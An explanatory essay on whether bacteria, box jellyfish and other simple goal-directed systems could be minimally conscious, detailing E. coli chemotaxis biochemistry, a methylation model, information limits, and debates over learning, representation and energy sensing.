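# Whether bacteria, jellyfish and other simple goal-directed systems are conscious

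## What the question is and what would count as an answer

Minimal consciousness is the simplest form that experience could take. A creature that has it feels or senses something, however faintly, but need not speak, reason or have any idea of itself. Biologists and philosophers disagree about which organisms have it. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Birch (2024) writes that he has met very few people who can sustain doubts about cats, dogs and rats, but that jellyfish, sea anemones and corals raise doubts even in people who have none about octopuses. Bacteria are a still more doubtful case. All these organisms behave in useful ways, and the dispute is over whether any of that behaviour comes with experience.

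Two organisms make the question concrete. The first, *Escherichia coli*, is a single-celled gut bacterium that swims by spinning several long filaments. It moves in fairly straight runs separated by tumbles, which last about a tenth of a second and turn it by about 60 degrees on average. When the food around it is getting richer, the cell tumbles less often, so its runs toward food last longer than its runs away, and over many runs it drifts toward the food.

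The Caribbean box jellyfish, *Tripedalia cystophora*, is about a centimetre across and hunts tiny crustaceans among mangrove roots. It has 24 eyes and no central brain, only four brain-like clusters of roughly a thousand nerve cells each, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023). If it turns away from a root too early it misses its food, and if it turns too late it may damage its soft body. *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* (Arnellos and Moreno, 2021) describes how the turn works. As a root comes near, the swimming pulses quicken, the bell contracts later on the side facing the root, and the thin muscular sheet around the bell's opening bulges toward that side, so the animal swings away. If the whole scene darkens evenly by the same amount, the jellyfish doesn't turn, so it is responding to an object in its field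 of view and not merely to a loss of light.

Does the sugar taste of anything to the bacterium? Does the root look like anything to the jellyfish?

### What "conscious" means

Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "conscious" and related words have several meanings. The biologist Dennis Bray wrote in 2009 that single cells are "aware of their surroundings", and explained that they detect chemicals, vibrations and light and respond selectively (quoted in Reducing Suffering's *Cognitive Abilities of Unicellular Organisms*). Cells are aware in that sense, but this doesn't settle whether there is anything it is like to be one. *Why is anything conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) gives the example of a thermostat, which certainly detects heat although there is presumably nothing it is like to be a thermostat.

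The question here is about phenomenal consciousness, a term the philosopher Ned Block coined in the 1990s for having any experience at all. The usual explanation comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper on bats: a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Birch admits that this is not really a definition, and many writers give examples instead. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in counting sensory experiences, vivid emotions and dreams as conscious, and the release of growth hormone as not. Muehlhauser adds a case from teenage basketball in which a twisted ankle began to hurt only seconds later, when the play ended. The nervous system was presumably processing the injury before there was any pain. People dispute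 the negative examples, though. Panpsychists, who hold that experience is everywhere in nature, do not accept that a rock lacks it.

Phenomenal consciousness differs from intelligence and from self-awareness. Birch adopts the philosopher Herbert Feigl's distinction between raw feeling, sapience (human-level intelligence and reflective thought) and selfhood (a unified self that lasts over time and knows itself as such). Perhaps nothing in nature has raw feeling without some degree of the other two, but the concept does not require them. Cognition, in the broad sense of taking in and using information, is also separate, since much of it happens in people without any experience. For example, a person holding a cup keeps adjusting their grip without feeling the adjustments. So a bacterium's lack of intelligence does not rule out experience, and clever behaviour is not enough to establish it.

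Valence is the positive or negative value that a state has for a system. Familiar human examples are the pleasantness of a meal and the awfulness of a toothache, but philosophers disagree about whether valence has to be felt. Some think it is only a felt quality, so unfelt valence makes no sense. Peter Carruthers thinks it is a representation of something as good or bad for the creature, which could be unconscious. Colin Klein and others treat it as a kind of command, roughly "more of this", and Birch thinks their view is compatible with either felt or unfelt valence. Sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it, and its swimming is sensitive to the difference. Its states therefore have valence in a thin sense, but this leaves open whether any of them feels good or bad.

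In its broad sense, "sentience" means felt experience of any kind, but Birch, like most writers on animal welfare, restricts it to experience that feels good or bad. An organism could be sentient in the broad sense without being sentient in Birch's. For example, Birch reports that the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nerve nets had a feeling with no content at all, like static on a television screen.

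### A schematic swimmer

Real organisms are complicated, so an invented swimmer is a useful illustration. It has one sensor, which measures the concentration of food in the water, and it stores the previous reading. It also has an energy level, which falls as it swims and rises as it feeds. Its only rule is to swim straight on if the new reading is higher than the old one and its energy is low, and otherwise to turn in a random direction. Then the new reading replaces the old one and the cycle repeats.

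Suppose energy below 5 counts as low, and the swimmer's energy is 3. It keeps going while its readings rise from 10 to 12 to 15, then turns when the next reading is 14. After it has fed, its energy is 8. Its readings now rise from 14 to 16, but it turns anyway because its energy is no longer low. All of its behavior comes from two stored numbers and one rule, which make it move toward food when its energy is low and stay in roughly the same place when it is not.

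On one view, this is already enough for minimal consciousness. The swimmer senses its surroundings (the food reading), registers its own state (the energy level) and acts in a way that improves its outcomes (the rule). On this view, any system with these three abilities has some experience, even if it has no brain and cannot learn.

Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, describes a view, popular in the later twentieth century, that experience is simply cognition as it seems from the inside. If that is right, experience arises by degrees as sensing and the control of behaviour evolve, and the remaining question is how little sensing and control is enough. Some writers set the minimum low. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2021), in *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness*, trace self-representation back to the stress response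 of bacteria. Solms and Friston (2018), in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, derive "sufficient conditions for attributing feeling" partly from the minimal physics of being alive.

A broad enough definition of "conscious" would make the claim that simple goal-directed systems are conscious trivially true. In 2022 a research team reported that a network of about a million cultured neurons, connected to the video game Pong, improved at the game within twenty minutes. The team called the network sentient, meaning that it responded to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Birch objects that all living cells would probably meet this standard, including those of a brain-dead person, and that it separates the word "sentient" from experience. The claim is worth arguing about only if "conscious" means having subjective experience.

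### The objection from learning

Learning is a change in an individual's behaviour that comes from its own history. Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated harmless stimulus, not caused by fatigue. In classical conditioning, a neutral signal repeatedly accompanies something that already triggers a response, until the signal alone triggers that response. In operant conditioning, an animal does something more or less often because of what followed when it did so before.

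The swimmer does not learn. It holds one reading for a moment, which is a memory of sorts, but its rule stays the same however many trips it makes. If such a creature existed, natural selection would have produced the rule, because ancestors with worse rules left fewer descendants. The objection is that such selection is not learning, and that a creature that cannot learn has no experience.

Bennett and colleagues describe real single cells in much the same way. They argue that natural selection hard-wired the cell's response to glucose, and that the cell is attracted to glucose without having a category of "glucose" or "sweet". Ginsburg and Jablonka (2010) make the other half of the objection in *Experiencing*, where they argue that experience originated with the evolution of associative learning, which includes classical and operant conditioning.

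Someone who thinks the swimmer is conscious can deny that consciousness needs learning or argue that natural selection counts as learning. White and Tani (2024) quote the neuroscientist György Buzsáki and colleagues, who describe learning rules that "either apply across generations" or within one lifetime. This description makes the second reply at least sound less strange.

This objection is weaker against the jellyfish than against the bacterium. The Copenhagen group found that box jellyfish adjust their distance from roots after failed turns. According to *Associative learning* (2023), a comment in *Current Biology*, nobody had convincingly demonstrated operant conditioning in jellyfish or their relatives before. Bennett and colleagues accept that the jellyfish learns but hold that there is nothing it is like to be one. They think experience begins with reafference, an animal's ability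 to tell sensory changes caused by its own movement from changes in the world, and give the housefly as an example. So the jellyfish qualifies as conscious if learning is enough, but may not if something more is required.

### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and markers

A sufficient condition for consciousness guarantees it, while a necessary condition is one that every conscious system meets. A marker is weaker than either, because its presence is only evidence of consciousness and its absence need not be evidence against it. Fever, for example, is a marker of infection. It makes infection more likely, but many infected people have no fever, and a fever can have other causes.

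The three-part claim gives a sufficient condition for consciousness, and the objection gives a necessary one. Other proposals give only a marker, such as unlimited associative learning, the open-ended ability to learn about new, compound and delayed stimuli. Confusing these three kinds of criteria leads to bad arguments on both sides. If sensing, registering and acting are merely necessary, finding all three in a bacterium does not show that it is conscious. A bacterium that never learns might still be conscious if learning is merely a marker.

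It is hard to find a necessary or sufficient condition for consciousness that is both safe and informative. Muehlhauser thinks there is a strong case that consciousness requires information processing of some sort, but bacteria process information, so this requirement excludes very little. A human nervous system together with a detailed report of experience is surely sufficient, but that doesn't help determine whether jellyfish are conscious.

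No behavioural test can directly show whether a simple system is conscious. Researchers can usually ask people what they experience. When an organism can't answer, they have only its behaviour to go on, and people do many of the same things with and without awareness. Muehlhauser quotes the neurologist Antonio Damasio on a patient who had a seizure mid-conversation. The man stopped speaking, drank from a cup of coffee, touched a vase, stood and walked to the door, all without answering to his name, and then came back to himself, perplexed. Other supposed signs of consciousness appear in the nerve network of the human gut, in short computer programs and in slime moulds, which can solve mazes without neurons. Muehlhauser adds that some experiences may be out of reach of introspection and report. If so, the patient may have been conscious during the seizure, and the evidence that people do such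 things unconsciously is weaker than it looks.

Counting a system's similarities to humans does not settle whether it is conscious. Muehlhauser borrows an example from the philosopher Gary Varner. Turkeys and cattle are both warm-blooded animals that people eat, but it would be silly to conclude that cattle hatch from eggs because turkeys do. We know which similarities matter in that case because biology has a theory of reproduction, whereas there are many theories of consciousness and none is generally accepted.

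Behaviour is still some evidence of consciousness. Birch holds that when a feeling such as pain explains an animal's behaviour well, the best explanation is usually that the animal has the feeling. A critic of the psychologist Arthur Reber, in Genetic Literacy Project's *Arguing for and against consciousness in single-celled organisms* (2019), suggests that reasoning of this kind may underlie Reber's Cellular Basis of Consciousness, the theory that all living cells and only living things are conscious. This reasoning is hard to apply to the schematic swimmer, because the two numbers and the rule already explain every turn it makes, and adding a feeling explains nothing more. That is a serious difficulty for inferring experience from behaviour this simple, but it does not show that the experience is absent. Humans are conscious, yet a complete account of the processes in a human brain would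 also seem to leave out what they feel like.

At most, we can judge whether meeting a given criterion should raise our confidence that an organism is conscious, and by how much. Muehlhauser suspects that the boundary of consciousness is as blurry as the boundary of life, so the question may not have a yes or no answer.

Moral status is thought to depend on the answer because many people hold that a being's interests matter for their own sake only if it has experiences. Muehlhauser regards this as perhaps the most commonly endorsed criterion. Birch emphasizes valence in particular, arguing that pain calls for relief because it feels bad.

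## Sensing: how a bacterium follows a chemical gradient

The schematic swimmer stored its last food reading as a number and compared the next reading with it. *E. coli* does something similar with molecules. Biologists understand this process in unusual detail, including the individual proteins and how fast they work.

### Runs, tumbles and attractants

The cell has about six helical filaments, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments gather into a bundle and push the cell forward in a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments work separately and the cell tumbles. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) gives a mean run of about 1 second at about 20 micrometres per second, which covers about twenty times the cell's width. Run lengths vary at random, and short runs are the most common. *Chemotaxis 1* (Lecuit, 2021)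 reproduces a 1972 track in which one cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at a mean speed of 21.2 micrometres per second. Its longest run lasted 3.57 seconds. A mutant that cannot follow gradients ran without tumbling for all 7.2 seconds of its track.

Each tumble leaves the cell pointing in a more or less random direction, so it does not steer. Runs toward an attractant (a chemical that draws the cells) get longer, but runs away from it last about as long as they would in water with no gradient, which is why Berg calls *E. coli* an "optimist".

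Bacteria detect the attractant molecules themselves rather than the energy they get from them. The biochemist Julius Adler showed this in the 1960s, in experiments that Lecuit also reproduces. Adler put a thin tube of a chemical into a drop of swimming bacteria and counted the cells inside it an hour later. Glycerol and pyruvate, which the cells readily use as fuel, attracted none. Mutants that lacked the enzymes for using the sugar galactose still gathered strongly around it, so a bacterium will climb a gradient of a sugar that is useless to it. Natural selection has favored responses to molecules that usually accompany good conditions, but the individual cell does not check whether they do.

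### From receptor to motor

The receptors are proteins that span the cell's membrane, and many of them sit in large clusters at one end of the cell. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, puts their number at more than 10,000 per cell. Inside the cell, the receptors are joined to CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins). Jiang, Ouyang and Tu (2010), in *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion*, describe how CheA controls the motors. CheA attaches a phosphate to itself and passes it to a small protein, CheY. CheY carrying the phosphate drifts through the cell to the motors, binds to them and makes clockwise rotation more likely, so the cell tends to tumble. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing phosphate from CheY, so the signal soon dies away unless CheA renews it.

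When an attractant molecule binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY then carries phosphate, so the motors keep turning counterclockwise and the run continues. This part of the pathway takes a fraction of a second. On its own it would guide the cell poorly, because the cell would swim straight wherever attractant was plentiful, even while moving away from the highest concentration.

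A slower loop corrects for this. An enzyme called CheR adds methyl groups (small chemical tags) to the receptors, and another, CheB, removes them. The receptor for the amino acid aspartate has four methylation sites. Methyl groups make CheA more active, and CheA activates CheB. When attractant binds, CheA's activity falls and CheB slows down, so methyl groups build up and CheA's activity climbs back toward its usual level. Binding tracks the current concentration, while methylation lags several seconds behind. Because CheA's activity depends on both, it reflects the difference between current and recent concentrations.

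Experiments on cells stuck to glass by a single filament show the comparison directly. The motor spins the cell's body, and researchers can watch which way it turns. According to Berg, after a very brief puff of aspartate, counterclockwise rotation becomes more likely for about 1 second, then less likely than normal for about 3 seconds, and then returns to normal. The motor's behaviour at any moment therefore depends on the concentration over the last 4 seconds, with the most recent second counting positively and the 3 seconds before it counting negatively. The rise and the dip have equal areas, so a constant concentration has no effect. Mutants without CheR and CheB show the rise but no dip, which is strong evidence that methylation supplies the negative part.

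The system is also very sensitive. Berg reports that when aspartate binds to one more of its roughly 600 receptors, the probability of counterclockwise rotation briefly rises by about 0.1.

Estimates of how long the memory lasts vary. The motor experiments gave 4 seconds. Later, *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2021) measured CheA's activity through a fluorescent signal and found that it recovers from a small stimulus with a time constant of 9.9 seconds. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) found 7.4 seconds with a different attractant and concentration. Responses to strong stimuli take longer to wear off, and *The cognitive cell* cites response memories of more than 5 minutes.

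Lyon thinks this deserves the word "memory", and quotes the biochemist Daniel Koshland's view that it is "no less real or useful to the bacterium" than human memory is to us. By memory Lyon means the retention of information for any length of time. Methylation clearly qualifies, though whether it stands for anything is a further question. The Dutch physics foundation FOM went further when it announced a study of this pathway in *Dynamics of a microbe's memory revealed by light* (2010), writing of cells' "seemingly sentient behavior". Lyon's claim, by contrast, is about cognition. The paper lists a broad biological meaning of each mental term beside a narrow human one, and for "awareness" the broad meaning is an orienting response and selective attention. "What it is like to be X" appears only in the narrow column.

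### Why the cell compares over time

A cell could in principle compare the concentration at its front and back and head for the richer side, but for *E. coli* the difference is tiny. If the concentration rises by 10 percent per millimetre, it differs by about 0.01 percent across a cell one micrometre wide. Over a run of 20 micrometres it changes by about 0.2 percent, twenty times as much.

Berg gives another reason why comparing front with back wouldn't work for *E. coli*. A moving cell runs into more molecules at its front than at its back whichever way it goes, and at *E. coli*'s speed this effect outweighs the difference due to the gradient. The concentration would seem to rise in whatever direction the cell swam. Slower, larger cells have less of this problem, and biologists think that white blood cells and the slime mould *Dictyostelium* do compare concentrations across their bodies.

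A 1974 experiment shows that *E. coli* compares concentrations over time. Berg and Douglas Brown put bacteria in a uniform solution and used an enzyme to produce attractant throughout it, so the concentration rose everywhere at once and there was no gradient to follow. The cells' runs still became longer, whichever way they were swimming.

A memory of a few seconds suits the way the cell swims. The cell has to average over about a second because molecules of the chemical arrive at random, and a shorter sample is too noisy. But collisions with water molecules gradually turn the cell, by as much as 90 degrees in 10 seconds, and it also tumbles about once a second. If it averaged for much longer, it would mostly be measuring directions it was no longer swimming in.

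### The model in three equations

Shimizu, Tu and Berg (2010), in *A modular gradient-sensing network for chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, treat the pathway as two connected parts, a fast one that responds to attractant and a slow one that adapts. Only three quantities change. They are the concentration *c*, the activity *a* of CheA on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average number *m* of methyl groups per receptor. In a simplified form, the model is:

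a = 1/(1 + exp(F))

F = N(ln c − αm) + constant

dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

F is the energy difference between the active and inactive states of a group of receptors, in units of kT, roughly the energy of random thermal motion. When F is large and positive, the group is nearly always inactive. N is the number of receptor units that switch together, and switching together accounts for much of the response's sensitivity. α is the energy that one methyl group contributes, k sets the speed of adaptation, and a₀ is the resting activity, which Shimizu and colleagues measured at about one third. The logarithm is an approximation that holds over a limited range of concentrations, more than a hundredfold for methylaspartate, a chemical relative of aspartate used in many of these experiments.

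The third equation follows if we assume that CheR adds methyl groups only to inactive receptors, at a rate kR(1 − a), and CheB removes them only from active ones, at a rate kB·a. The difference between the two rates is then k(a₀ − a), with k = kR + kB and a₀ = kR/(kR + kB). The cell doesn't need to store a₀ as a target, because the balance between the two enzymes sets it.

This is why the activity returns to the same level at any steady concentration. If the activity is below a₀, m rises, which lowers F and raises the activity. If it is above a₀, the opposite happens. The system can come to rest only when a = a₀, so the resting activity of CheA doesn't depend on the concentration. F must also settle at the same value every time, so ln c − αm is constant at rest and m settles at (ln c)/α plus a constant. Methylation therefore tracks the logarithm of the concentration.

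Now suppose the concentration suddenly doubles. For methylaspartate, Jiang and colleagues use a value of about 1.7 kT for α. Each doubling adds ln 2, or 0.69, to ln c, so m has to rise by 0.69/1.7, which is about 0.41. That is roughly two extra methyl groups for every five receptors. If the receptors switch in teams of six, the numbers are:

| | Concentration | Methyl groups per receptor | F (in kT) | Activity |
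|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | c | m | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Just after | 2c | m | 4.85 | 0.01 |
| After adapting | 2c | m + 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The activity drops almost to zero and then recovers completely. The size of the team affects how far the activity drops but not how many methyl groups it takes to recover. By the same arithmetic, one methyl group can offset a roughly 5.5-fold rise in concentration, since exp(1.7) is about 5.5.

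The model gives a recovery time of a minute or two after a sudden doubling of concentration, based on measurements by Shimizu and colleagues. They exposed cells to concentrations that rose or fell exponentially, so that ln c changed at a constant rate. The activity shifted to a new level and stayed there, as the model predicts, because the enzymes have to add or remove methyl groups at a steady rate to keep up. The estimate uses their finding that, for slow changes, the activity fell by about 0.03 for each 0.001 per second increase in the rate at which ln c rose.

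A swimming cell never meets a sudden doubling of concentration, because diffusion smooths concentrations out. In the steepest gradient that Mattingly and colleagues used in 2021, a cell drifting at the average speed would take about 17 minutes to reach a place with twice the concentration, and methylation would keep up with the change throughout. When Jiang and colleagues simulated populations of about a thousand cells in exponential gradients, the cells climbed at a constant speed while their methylation rose to match, and they slowed only when their receptors were running out of free methylation sites. The model had no adjustable parameters, and it also matched the classic capillary experiments.

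Berg attributed the bacterium's "optimism" to a threshold below which the cell ignores slowly worsening conditions. Shimizu and colleagues found no such threshold in CheA's activity, for rises or falls, so if one exists, it is presumably further along the signalling pathway, nearer the motors.

Berg also simulated the whole process. In the simulation, a single number sets the chance of a tumble. It is calculated by weighting the last 4 seconds of concentration as in the aspartate experiment. Berg jokingly suggested that one might call this number "happiness". The joke is also a fair warning, because the number is high when things have been getting better for the cell, and it makes the cell carry on with what it is doing, much as a feeling of satisfaction would in an animal. But as with the schematic swimmer, we can explain the swimming by the number alone, whatever we call it.

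### How much the cell finds out

Information theory measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a cell is swimming up or down the gradient. To answer that question before each tumble, the cell would need about 1 bit per second.

In their 2021 paper, Mattingly and colleagues measured how much a bacterium learns about a gradient. They fixed hundreds of cells in place and recorded how CheA's activity responded to 10 percent steps in concentration, and how much it fluctuated when the concentration was constant. They combined this with the tracks of freely swimming cells to calculate how much information the history of CheA's activity could provide about the current rate of change in concentration. They found 0.22 bits per second multiplied by the square of the gradient's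 steepness. This is about 0.002 bits per second if the concentration changes by about 10 percent per millimetre, and about 0.035 at four times that steepness. At 0.01 bits per second, which is typical of shallow gradients, a bacterium would need well over a minute and dozens of runs to gather the equivalent of one yes-or-no answer.

The reason is that CheA's activity is noisy. The measured sensitivity implies that a one-second run straight up a gradient of 10 percent per millimetre shifts this activity by about 0.0035. The activity's spontaneous fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.092, more than twenty times larger.

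Even so, the cells climb the gradient. Mattingly and colleagues derived the maximum speed at which any swimmer of this kind could climb with a given rate of information. This maximum grows with the square root of the information rate, so even a hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb at about 6 percent of swimming speed. Real cells reached 66 percent of the maximum, with an uncertainty of 5 percentage points.

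In 2024 Mattingly and colleagues found that bacteria are far from perfect sensors. In shallow gradients, CheA's activity carries only about 1 percent of the information in the arriving molecules, rising to about 10 percent in the steepest gradient they considered. Most of the loss happens inside the cell. Possible reasons include the resources a better sensor would require and the need to work over a wide range of concentrations and with many different chemicals. Biophysicists had long thought that bacteria were nearly perfect sensors. In 1977 Berg and the physicist Edward Purcell calculated the limit that the random arrival of molecules places on any sensor, and argued that bacteria approach it.

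This doesn't necessarily make *E. coli* bad at chemotaxis. Endres (2026) notes in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that in simulations, an ideal cell that used all the arriving information would drift only a few times faster. In a later paper, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), Endres argues that the cell's strategy protects it from noise. Misreadings make some runs too long and others too short, but because the cell picks its directions at random, the errors fall equally on runs up and down the gradient and cancel out on average. By contrast, a *Dictyostelium* cell that misjudges the gradient sets off in the wrong direction, and its errors don't cancel out. Endres's argument assumes shallow gradients and well-behaved noise, so it may fail in steep gradients.

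The pathway never computes the direction of the food, and CheA's resting activity doesn't reflect how much food there is. If the cell had an experience based on this signal, it would be at most a faint and unreliable sense that things had recently been getting better or worse.

### Droplets that follow gradients

Some objects follow gradients without any of this machinery. Active materials are synthetic materials that propel themselves, and the best known are oil droplets in water. A chemical difference between one side of a droplet and the other typically makes its surface tension uneven, which causes the surface to flow and carry the droplet along. The droplet has no receptors, kinase or store of earlier readings. *Directed droplet motion* (2026) describes cell-sized droplets containing enzymes that make the surrounding water more or less acidic. The resulting gradient draws neighbouring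 droplets toward one another, and the review compares this to chemotaxis. Researchers use mental terms for droplets too, as in the title *Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets* (2026).

In *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, Brancazio and Meyer note that if we didn't know the droplets weren't alive, we might think they were chasing food or avoiding harm. They reject a dilemma from the philosopher Patrick McGivern. The dilemma is that physicists can learn about real fluids from very simple models because the models themselves flow, so if we learn about cognition from droplets in the same way, the droplets must be cognitive, and if they aren't, they are no use as models of it. Brancazio and Meyer find nothing in the droplets' organisation or behaviour that shows the essential features of cognition, which they understand as serving the needs of a living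 thing. But they think droplets are still useful, because droplets can do things, such as following a gradient, that researchers had expected to require internal representations, and so show that these things don't require them.

Gradient-following is evidence of experience only if we would expect to see it more often in things that have experience than in things that don't. Oil droplets can follow chemical gradients too, and hardly anyone thinks they feel anything. So seeing a bacterium follow a gradient should barely raise our confidence that it has experience, however purposeful it looks under a microscope.

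This does not count against bacterial experience either. Reber, who thinks only living cells are conscious, can say that the droplet lacks what matters because it isn't alive. But he can't use the swimming itself as support. The bacterium and the droplet end up in similar places through very different mechanisms, so any reason to think the bacterium has experience must lie in its mechanism: the stored information about the past, the comparison and the feedback that resets it.

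## Registering internal state: when a state stands for something

The methyl groups on an *E. coli* cell's receptors keep a trace of recent chemical concentrations. This trace seems to be about the water the cell swam through a few seconds ago, though plenty of physical traces aren't about anything. A state that is about the world looks more like the beginnings of a mind than a run or a tumble does. But the claim that a bacterium "registers" a state could mean at least three different things.

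### Affecting, tracking and standing for

On the weakest reading, the organism has a state that affects what it does. A bacterium's rod shape qualifies, though nobody thinks it stands for anything. According to *Principles of Minimal Cognition* (van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken, 2006), the shape makes collisions with water molecules turn the cell less, which improves its chemotaxis.

On a stronger reading, the state tracks something, meaning that it reliably varies with that thing and so carries information about it. Muehlhauser's report for Open Philanthropy explains a representation as a thing that carries information about something else. But tracking is very common. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, gives the example of a bent branch, which keeps a trace of the forces that bent it.

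On the strongest interpretation, the state has the function of standing for something, so it can be wrong. A car's fuel gauge has the function of showing how much fuel is in the tank, so a gauge stuck at "full" is wrong when the tank is half empty. The car's weight also rises and falls with the fuel, but it doesn't have that function, so the weight added by a suitcase isn't an error about the fuel. Only states like the gauge's count as representations here.

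Theorists disagree about when a state stands for something. The Brains Blog's *Representing Plants* (2017) suggests that the effect of sunlight on a plant's light-sensitive cells is arguably also a sign of the sun, rather like the image in an eye, though the post adds that this depends on one particular theory of representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* notes that some theorists, including the psychologist James Gibson, deny that mental representations exist at all.

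### Testing the methylation level

The methylation level easily passes the covariation test, since it follows the concentration of a few seconds ago, but the information is crude. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) points out that *E. coli* has only five types of receptor for about fifty attractants and repellents, so the level on one type can't show which chemical was there.

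Biosemantic theories, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan did much to develop, hold that what a state stands for depends on what natural selection favoured it for doing. Methylation plausibly has a function in this sense, since without it the cell can't compare the present with the past. We can describe that function as keeping a record of earlier concentrations or as resetting the receptors so that they stay sensitive, and van Duijn and colleagues describe it both ways. Methylation probably does both, because the reset works only if the methylation level follows the concentration.

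The possibility of error is harder to assess. Adler showed that a cell can be fooled by a chemical that resembles food but can't feed it. The cell's methylation level rises as it would near real food, and the cell ends up somewhere with nothing to eat. Adler also found that chemicals with similar structures compete with one another as attractants, which we would expect if the look-alike takes the real food's place on the receptor.

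If the methylation level stands for food, the fooled cell has misrepresented its surroundings. But if it stands for the recent concentration of anything that binds to this receptor, it is accurate but did not help the cell. The cell's behaviour can't settle which is right, because it fits "food" and "food or anything that binds like food" equally well. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

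What a receptor evolved to detect gives a little evidence about whether a cell can be wrong about food. *Pseudomonas putida*, a soil bacterium, has a receptor for benzoate and related compounds. *Metabolic Value Chemoattractants Are Preferentially Recognized at Broad Ligand Range Chemoreceptor* compares 15 of these compounds, only one of which the bacterium can grow on. That compound fills half the receptors at about 7 micromolar, while the others need about 63 on average. The others also attract the cells, but the receptor seems to be tuned toward food, which favours the view that the cell can be wrong about food. However, *Structural basis for ligand recognition by a Cache chemosensory domain* reports that in the related *Pseudomonas syringae*, attraction only partly matches a chemical's value as a nutrient. Bacteria also swim toward chemicals they can't digest, some of which may be signs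 of a host. A cell that follows a sign of a host isn't mistaken about food, because the chemical was never a sign of food.

A simpler kind of error doesn't depend on food. The enzymes that add and remove methyl groups act partly at random, so the methylation level can presumably drift while the concentration stays the same. If the level's job is to reflect the recent concentration, this drift makes it slightly wrong. So the level passes the test of error on a modest reading. On the more interesting reading, the answer depends on a dispute about content that the biology hasn't settled.

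The last test is whether an organism can use the state when the thing it stands for is absent. The methylation level also passes this test in a thin sense, because the past concentration is gone by the time the cell uses the record of it. But the level works only in combination with whatever is binding to the receptors now, and it soon adjusts to new conditions. The cell can't use it to return to a place it left. A food-storing bird, by contrast, can find hundreds or thousands of seeds months after hiding them.

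Horsman, Kendon and colleagues (2017) argue that bacteria represent information using arbitrary signal molecules. The arbitrariness supports their argument. CheY doesn't resemble food, and a different protein could have carried the same signal, much as a different word could have meant "food". But the tests support, at most, the claim that bacteria keep a brief record of how much of something there was, and many unfelt states in a human nervous system would pass them more easily.

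### Does the cell register its own condition?

The methylation level is inside the cell, but it tracks conditions outside. The schematic swimmer also had an energy level, which tracked the swimmer's own condition. Because of Adler's experiments, most researchers believed for decades that nothing in *E. coli* played a similar part in chemotaxis, and they concentrated on the path from receptors to motors.

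Later findings complicated this. Egbert and colleagues report that Igor Zhulin and others saw *E. coli* move toward glycerol at concentrations similar to those that hadn't attracted Adler's cells. There is also evidence that the bacterium's movement toward oxygen and the nutrients proline and succinate depends on metabolism, the chemical processes by which the cell gets energy and builds itself. Egbert (2013) reports in *Bacterial Chemotaxis* that mutants without the normal chemotaxis machinery still show limited chemotaxis.

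The cell's energy sensors explain some of this. *E. coli* gets energy by passing electrons along a chain of molecules in its membrane, which pumps protons out of the cell and stores energy, much like charging a battery. In *The Aer protein and the serine chemoreceptor Tsr independently sense intracellular energy* (1997), Rebbapragada, Johnson and colleagues identified a protein, Aer, that senses the cell's energy level instead of its surroundings. *Characterization of CetA and CetB, a bipartite energy taxis system* explains that Aer responds to the state of the electron chain, while Tsr, a receptor for the amino acid serine, also responds to the force of the protons. Both signal the motors through CheA and CheY. Oxygen, light and digestible food can all change the energy level, and the sensors respond to the change whatever caused it (*In search of higher energy*, 1998). Biologists call this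 behaviour energy taxis.

Energy taxis matters even more in *Azospirillum brasilense*, another soil bacterium. Chemicals that resemble its attractants don't attract it unless it can use them. If researchers block its ability to digest one attractant, it stops moving toward that one but still moves toward the others. When another usable fuel is present, it stops moving toward any of the attractants studied, much as the schematic swimmer turns away from food once it has fed. This bacterium would be much harder to fool with a fake food than *E. coli* would.

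In an inflamed gut, immune cells release chemicals that turn some ordinary compounds into nitrate and tetrathionate, which *Salmonella* can use in place of oxygen. *Salmonella Uses Energy Taxis to Benefit from Intestinal Inflammation* finds that energy taxis improves the bacterium's fitness there by bringing it to these compounds. This is good evidence that natural selection has favoured sensing energy, and so that a sensor like Aer has the function of standing for the cell's energy supply. Such a sensor can presumably also be wrong, for instance if a chemical disturbs the electron chain without giving the cell any energy. So some bacteria plausibly register their own condition in the strongest of the three senses.

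A cell could respond to its own condition without representing it. Egbert and colleagues simulated a bacterium that has no sensors and whose whole metabolism is modelled as a single type of molecule. The molecule uses food and energy to make more of itself, and it breaks down over time. The more of it there is, the more often the cell tumbles. Well-fed cells therefore tumble on the spot while starving ones swim off, so the cells tend to end up where the food is. The amount of the molecule affects the swimming and tracks how well the metabolism is going, but the molecule is a working part of the metabolism rather than something that measures it.

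Egbert's later simulations show why a cell might benefit from sensing both inside and outside. A simulated cell dies if the level of its metabolic product gets too low or too high. One kind of cell sought a fixed concentration of food whatever its internal condition. Two others responded only to the inside, one to the amount of metabolic product and one to how fast that amount was changing. Even with the best settings Egbert could find, each of these three kinds died in some conditions that it could have survived. A fourth kind, which switched between responding to the food and to the product's rate of change, survived in more conditions. The model is too abstract to predict what any real species does, but its results make it less surprising that *E. coli* has both kinds of sensing.

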